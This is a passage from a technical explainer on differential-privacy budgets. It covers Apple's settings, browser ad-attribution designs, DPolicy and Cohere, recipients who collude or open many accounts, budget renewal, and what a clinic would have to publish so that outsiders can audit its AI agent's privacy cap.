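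Apple has since published its settings, including an ε of 4 for emoji with at most one report a day, but it still states its limits per day. In *DPolicy*, Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) call Apple a notable exception for listing all its uses of differential privacy in one document, but point out that the document doesn't discuss their cumulative effect. They also cite a 2022 attack by Gadotti and colleagues that used repeated observations to extract sensitive information from Apple's method.

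### Budgets kept in the browser

Advertisers want to know how many people bought something after seeing an ad, and browser makers want to tell them without letting them track anyone. In a design that a working group of the web standards body W3C has been developing, the budget sits on each person's device:

1. The browser privately records which ads it has shown.
2. When the person buys something, the shop's site asks the browser for a report.
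3. The browser checks how much budget that site has left for each recent week. It leaves out the ads from any week whose budget has run out.
4. It sends an encrypted report, which looks the same whether or not anything is missing.
5. A separate service adds up many reports and releases only a noisy total.

*Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) works out the accounting, which is a form of the individual accounting described earlier. The shop's totals are therefore too low once many devices have run out of budget.

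A budget for each site doesn't limit what several sites can learn together. *Big Bird* (2025), by some of the same researchers, therefore adds a second budget on each device that covers all sites. A hostile site could use up this shared budget and leave nothing for honest ones, so *Big Bird* sets quotas on how much of it any one site can cause the browser to deduct. It also ties new quotas to user actions, so that an attacker can't obtain hundreds of them by redirecting one visitor through hundreds of domains.

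Such a system may never have many users. Mozilla tried an early version in Firefox in 2024. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire Chrome's own attribution system, citing low adoption, and support work on a shared standard. That left the W3C draft as the main design going into 2026.

### Several budgets at once

These organisations all reported an ε, but for Apple it covered one report or one day, and in the browser design it covers what one site learns about one device in one week. The final NIST guidelines, published in 2025 as Special Publication 800-226, arrange the questions an evaluator should ask in a pyramid. The value of ε and the protected unit are at the top, the correctness and usefulness of the algorithm are below them, and security, how the organisation collects data, and whom people have to trust are at the bottom. A weakness at any level undermines the levels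 above it, so a small ε is weak evidence of privacy on its own.

Küchler and colleagues address a related problem, which is that a single total for a whole organisation soon becomes too large to be meaningful. Their system, DPolicy, keeps many totals instead. Each rule specifies a cap, a protected unit and which releases it covers, and a release can go ahead only if it stays within the cap of every rule that applies to it.

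In one example, everything released about a user has a cap of 10, and each high-risk attribute has a cap of 3. Related attributes can also share a cap. A clinic that limits releases about HIV could set a second, looser limit covering both HIV and antiviral prescriptions, which are strongly connected with HIV.

Models that outsiders can only query may have a larger privacy budget than published statistics, because known attacks on such models fall well short of the theoretical worst case. In one test, ordinary releases could use a privacy budget of up to 2, and all releases together could use up to 10. The extra allowance depends on a judgement about today's attackers, and no theorem supports it.

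A rule can limit the privacy loss for one month of a user's data or for all of it. Küchler and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Wikimedia Foundation, which publishes noisy counts of page views every day. For one user's activity on one day, ρ is 0.015, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.8 at a δ of one in a million. To cover a month, they treat 31 days as a group. In zCDP, a group of size k multiplies ρ by k², which gives an ε of 41.94. If Wikimedia also counted at most 70 views per user each month, ε would fall to 6.72.

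The 41.94 is needlessly high, though. If each day's table uses only that day's views and fresh noise, a user's views over a 31-day month affect 31 separate releases, one per day. The ρ values of those releases add up to 0.465, which the simple conversion turns into an ε of about 5.5. Over a year, the same method gives an ε of about 23, still far above 0.8.

Küchler and colleagues tested DPolicy in a simulation of 20 weeks, with about 500 requests a week competing for budget. They compared it with Cohere, an earlier system that has only one total per user. As that total rose towards 20, Cohere exceeded the narrower limits for sensitive data and for single months, which it did not enforce. DPolicy never exceeded them. A fairer comparison sets Cohere's whole budget at 5, the limit for the most sensitive category. Both systems then stayed within that limit, but DPolicy did considerably more useful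 work because it could use more budget on other data.

All of this assumes that every release comes with a correct privacy loss and correct labels. Analysts who submit a few hundred database queries a week might be able to supply them. An agent that writes thousands of messages in ordinary English would need software to supply them, and few of those messages have a known loss, as the previous section showed.

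### Recipients who pool what they learn

Suppose the clinic gives each outside researcher a separate budget with ε = 1. A researcher who starts out 50% sure that Maria Lopez is in the records can become at most 73% sure. If three researchers pool their answers, the total ε is 3 and they can become up to 95% sure. Küchler and colleagues give a similar example in which independent attacks on two machine learning models each produce a belief of 75%, and combining them produces 90%.

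One remedy is to keep a single ledger for all recipients. Its limit holds even if they share everything they receive, but fifty researchers then have to divide a budget that one of them could have used alone. If each gets an equal part of a total ε of 1 and uses it for one count, the noise has a scale of 50 under plain addition, or about 38 under zCDP at a δ of one in a million. Either would make a count of 41 patients too noisy to be useful.

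The clinic could instead give everyone the same stored noisy answer, as RootGuard does with medical values, so that researchers who pool their answers learn nothing extra. This works only if the researchers want the same statistics. Giving anyone a more accurate answer later would draw on the budget again.

The clinic could also assume that no more than a few recipients will collude. If at most three pool their answers, separate caps of 1 limit the total to 3. Contracts can forbid sharing, but the clinic has no good way to check compliance, and two recipients may belong to the same company or send their data to the same cloud provider.

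### New accounts and drained budgets

A budget for each user also fails if one person can open many accounts. Someone with 20 accounts, each capped at 1, has a total budget of 20. Verifying identities makes this harder, but it costs money, excludes some legitimate users and gives the clinic more personal data to protect. It also doesn't stop someone from asking friends to query the agent for them.

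The stronger remedy is to attach the budget to the patient whose data the agent uses, regardless of who is asking, so that new accounts bring no new budget. But a hostile user could then deliberately use up the budget that honest users share. With a shared cap of ε = 1, ten counts at ε = 0.1 each would exhaust it, and nobody could query those records again. Under individual accounting, the attacker could target particular patients, for example by asking about one disease until every patient who has it drops out of later answers.

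Quotas like those in *Big Bird* limit how much damage one user can do. The clinic could also release its budget gradually, as Cohere does by guaranteeing that at least a fixed part is available in each round. Both methods leave some of the budget unused when honest users don't need their share. Quotas are also vulnerable to new accounts, because an attacker with 20 accounts gets 20 quotas. The attacker still can't learn more than the shared cap allows, but can again use up the budget that other users need. The clinic therefore needs some check on identity to keep the service usable, in addition to the shared cap that protects its patients.

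The same choice arises when a disclosure budget counts fields or bits. A recipient can evade a per-recipient total by opening new accounts. With a single total for Lopez's file, an insurer's idle questions could use up the budget the agent needs for an urgent letter to her surgeon, so the clinic would have to reserve part of it for her care or exempt such letters.

### Renewal

A budget that renews limits the rate of disclosure. If ε = 1 each day, adding the daily budgets gives a yearly bound of ε = 365. The zCDP formula lowers this to about 283 at a δ of one in a million, but both bounds are too large to protect anyone.

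To hold a whole year to ε = 1, the clinic would have to spread the budget over 365 days. A single daily count would then need noise with a scale of 365 under plain addition, or about 102 under zCDP. The next year would need its own budget. A permanent cap on the total requires yearly budgets that shrink. If the clinic uses half of what remains each year, it never exceeds the cap, but the noise doubles every year and by the tenth year is more than 500 times as large as in the first.

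Some systems get around this limit by dropping users whose privacy budgets have run out and adding new ones. That suits a website with a constant supply of new visitors, but a clinic can't replace its patients, and its statistics would leave out those who had been there longest.

Another option is to promise protection only for each month's data. This is reasonable for things that change, such as which pages somebody reads. Küchler and colleagues warn that it adds no protection for facts that stay the same, such as country of residence. Lopez's diabetes will appear in her records every month for the rest of her life, so a monthly budget lets the clinic disclose a little more about it each month.

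The remedy that adds the least privacy loss is to renew the budget only when the data have changed enough to need a new answer. Until then, the agent can repeat its stored answers with no further privacy loss. Recipients have to accept figures that may be months old, and the decision to update must not depend on the raw records unless the clinic makes it with a differentially private method and counts the resulting privacy loss.

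### Memory that outlasts the session

A per-session budget has the same weakness as a daily one, because recipients remember what they learned in earlier sessions. The AI tutor's ledger reset each session, so it did little against split requests.

When an agent saves notes based on raw records, later uses of those notes have to count as new accesses. If the agent saves a note about Lopez's file on Monday, the note needs a link to her account so that the ledger can count its use on Tuesday. The clinic has to maintain these links for as long as the notes exist. It also has to protect the ledger, which reveals whose data the agent has used.

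Deleting the agent's memory is simpler. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 takes a similar approach for AI companions used by minors. According to the law firm Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), operators may not use health or personal information that they acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Under such a rule, a clinic's agent would have to ask patients the same questions at every visit. The rule also wouldn't stop an insurer from remembering what the agent had told it.

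### What outsiders need in order to check a cap

Tang and colleagues had to reverse-engineer Apple's software, whereas Terada and colleagues could reproduce the census total from published budget documents and code. Anyone who publishes an ε needs to state its accounting scope, as Zhang argues for retrieval systems. A clinic that wanted others to check its agent's cap would have to publish at least the following.

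| What to publish | What others could then check |
|---|---|
| The protected unit and the limit on each person's records | Whether the cap covers a patient or only one visit |
| The cap, its unit and the formula for adding up losses | Whether the total is correct |
| The start date and any renewal | How much the agent may disclose in a year or a lifetime |
| Which recipients and channels count towards the total | Whether pooling or an uncounted tool call could defeat the cap |
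| Which facts are exempt, and for whom | What the cap doesn't limit |
| The code that adds noise and makes deductions | Whether the software does what the clinic promises |

The census shows why the exemptions matter. The Bureau published exact counts of housing units in every block and the exact location of each occupied nursing home. Cumings-Menon and colleagues point out that anyone who knows a person's block can therefore sometimes rule out that the person is in a nursing home, whatever the value of ρ.

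Researchers have called for a public register of such figures, called an epsilon registry, and the company Oblivious runs one. Lopez could use it to compare her clinic's promise with others. But individual patients' remaining budgets have to stay hidden.

Publishing all this still wouldn't prove that every release goes through the ledger. To prove that, the clinic would have to let an independent auditor record everything that leaves its network, including tool calls and the data that cloud providers can see, and match it against the ledger's entries. A message with no matching entry and no exemption would show that the cap had failed. The auditor would hold a copy of the clinic's most sensitive traffic, so it would need strict security.
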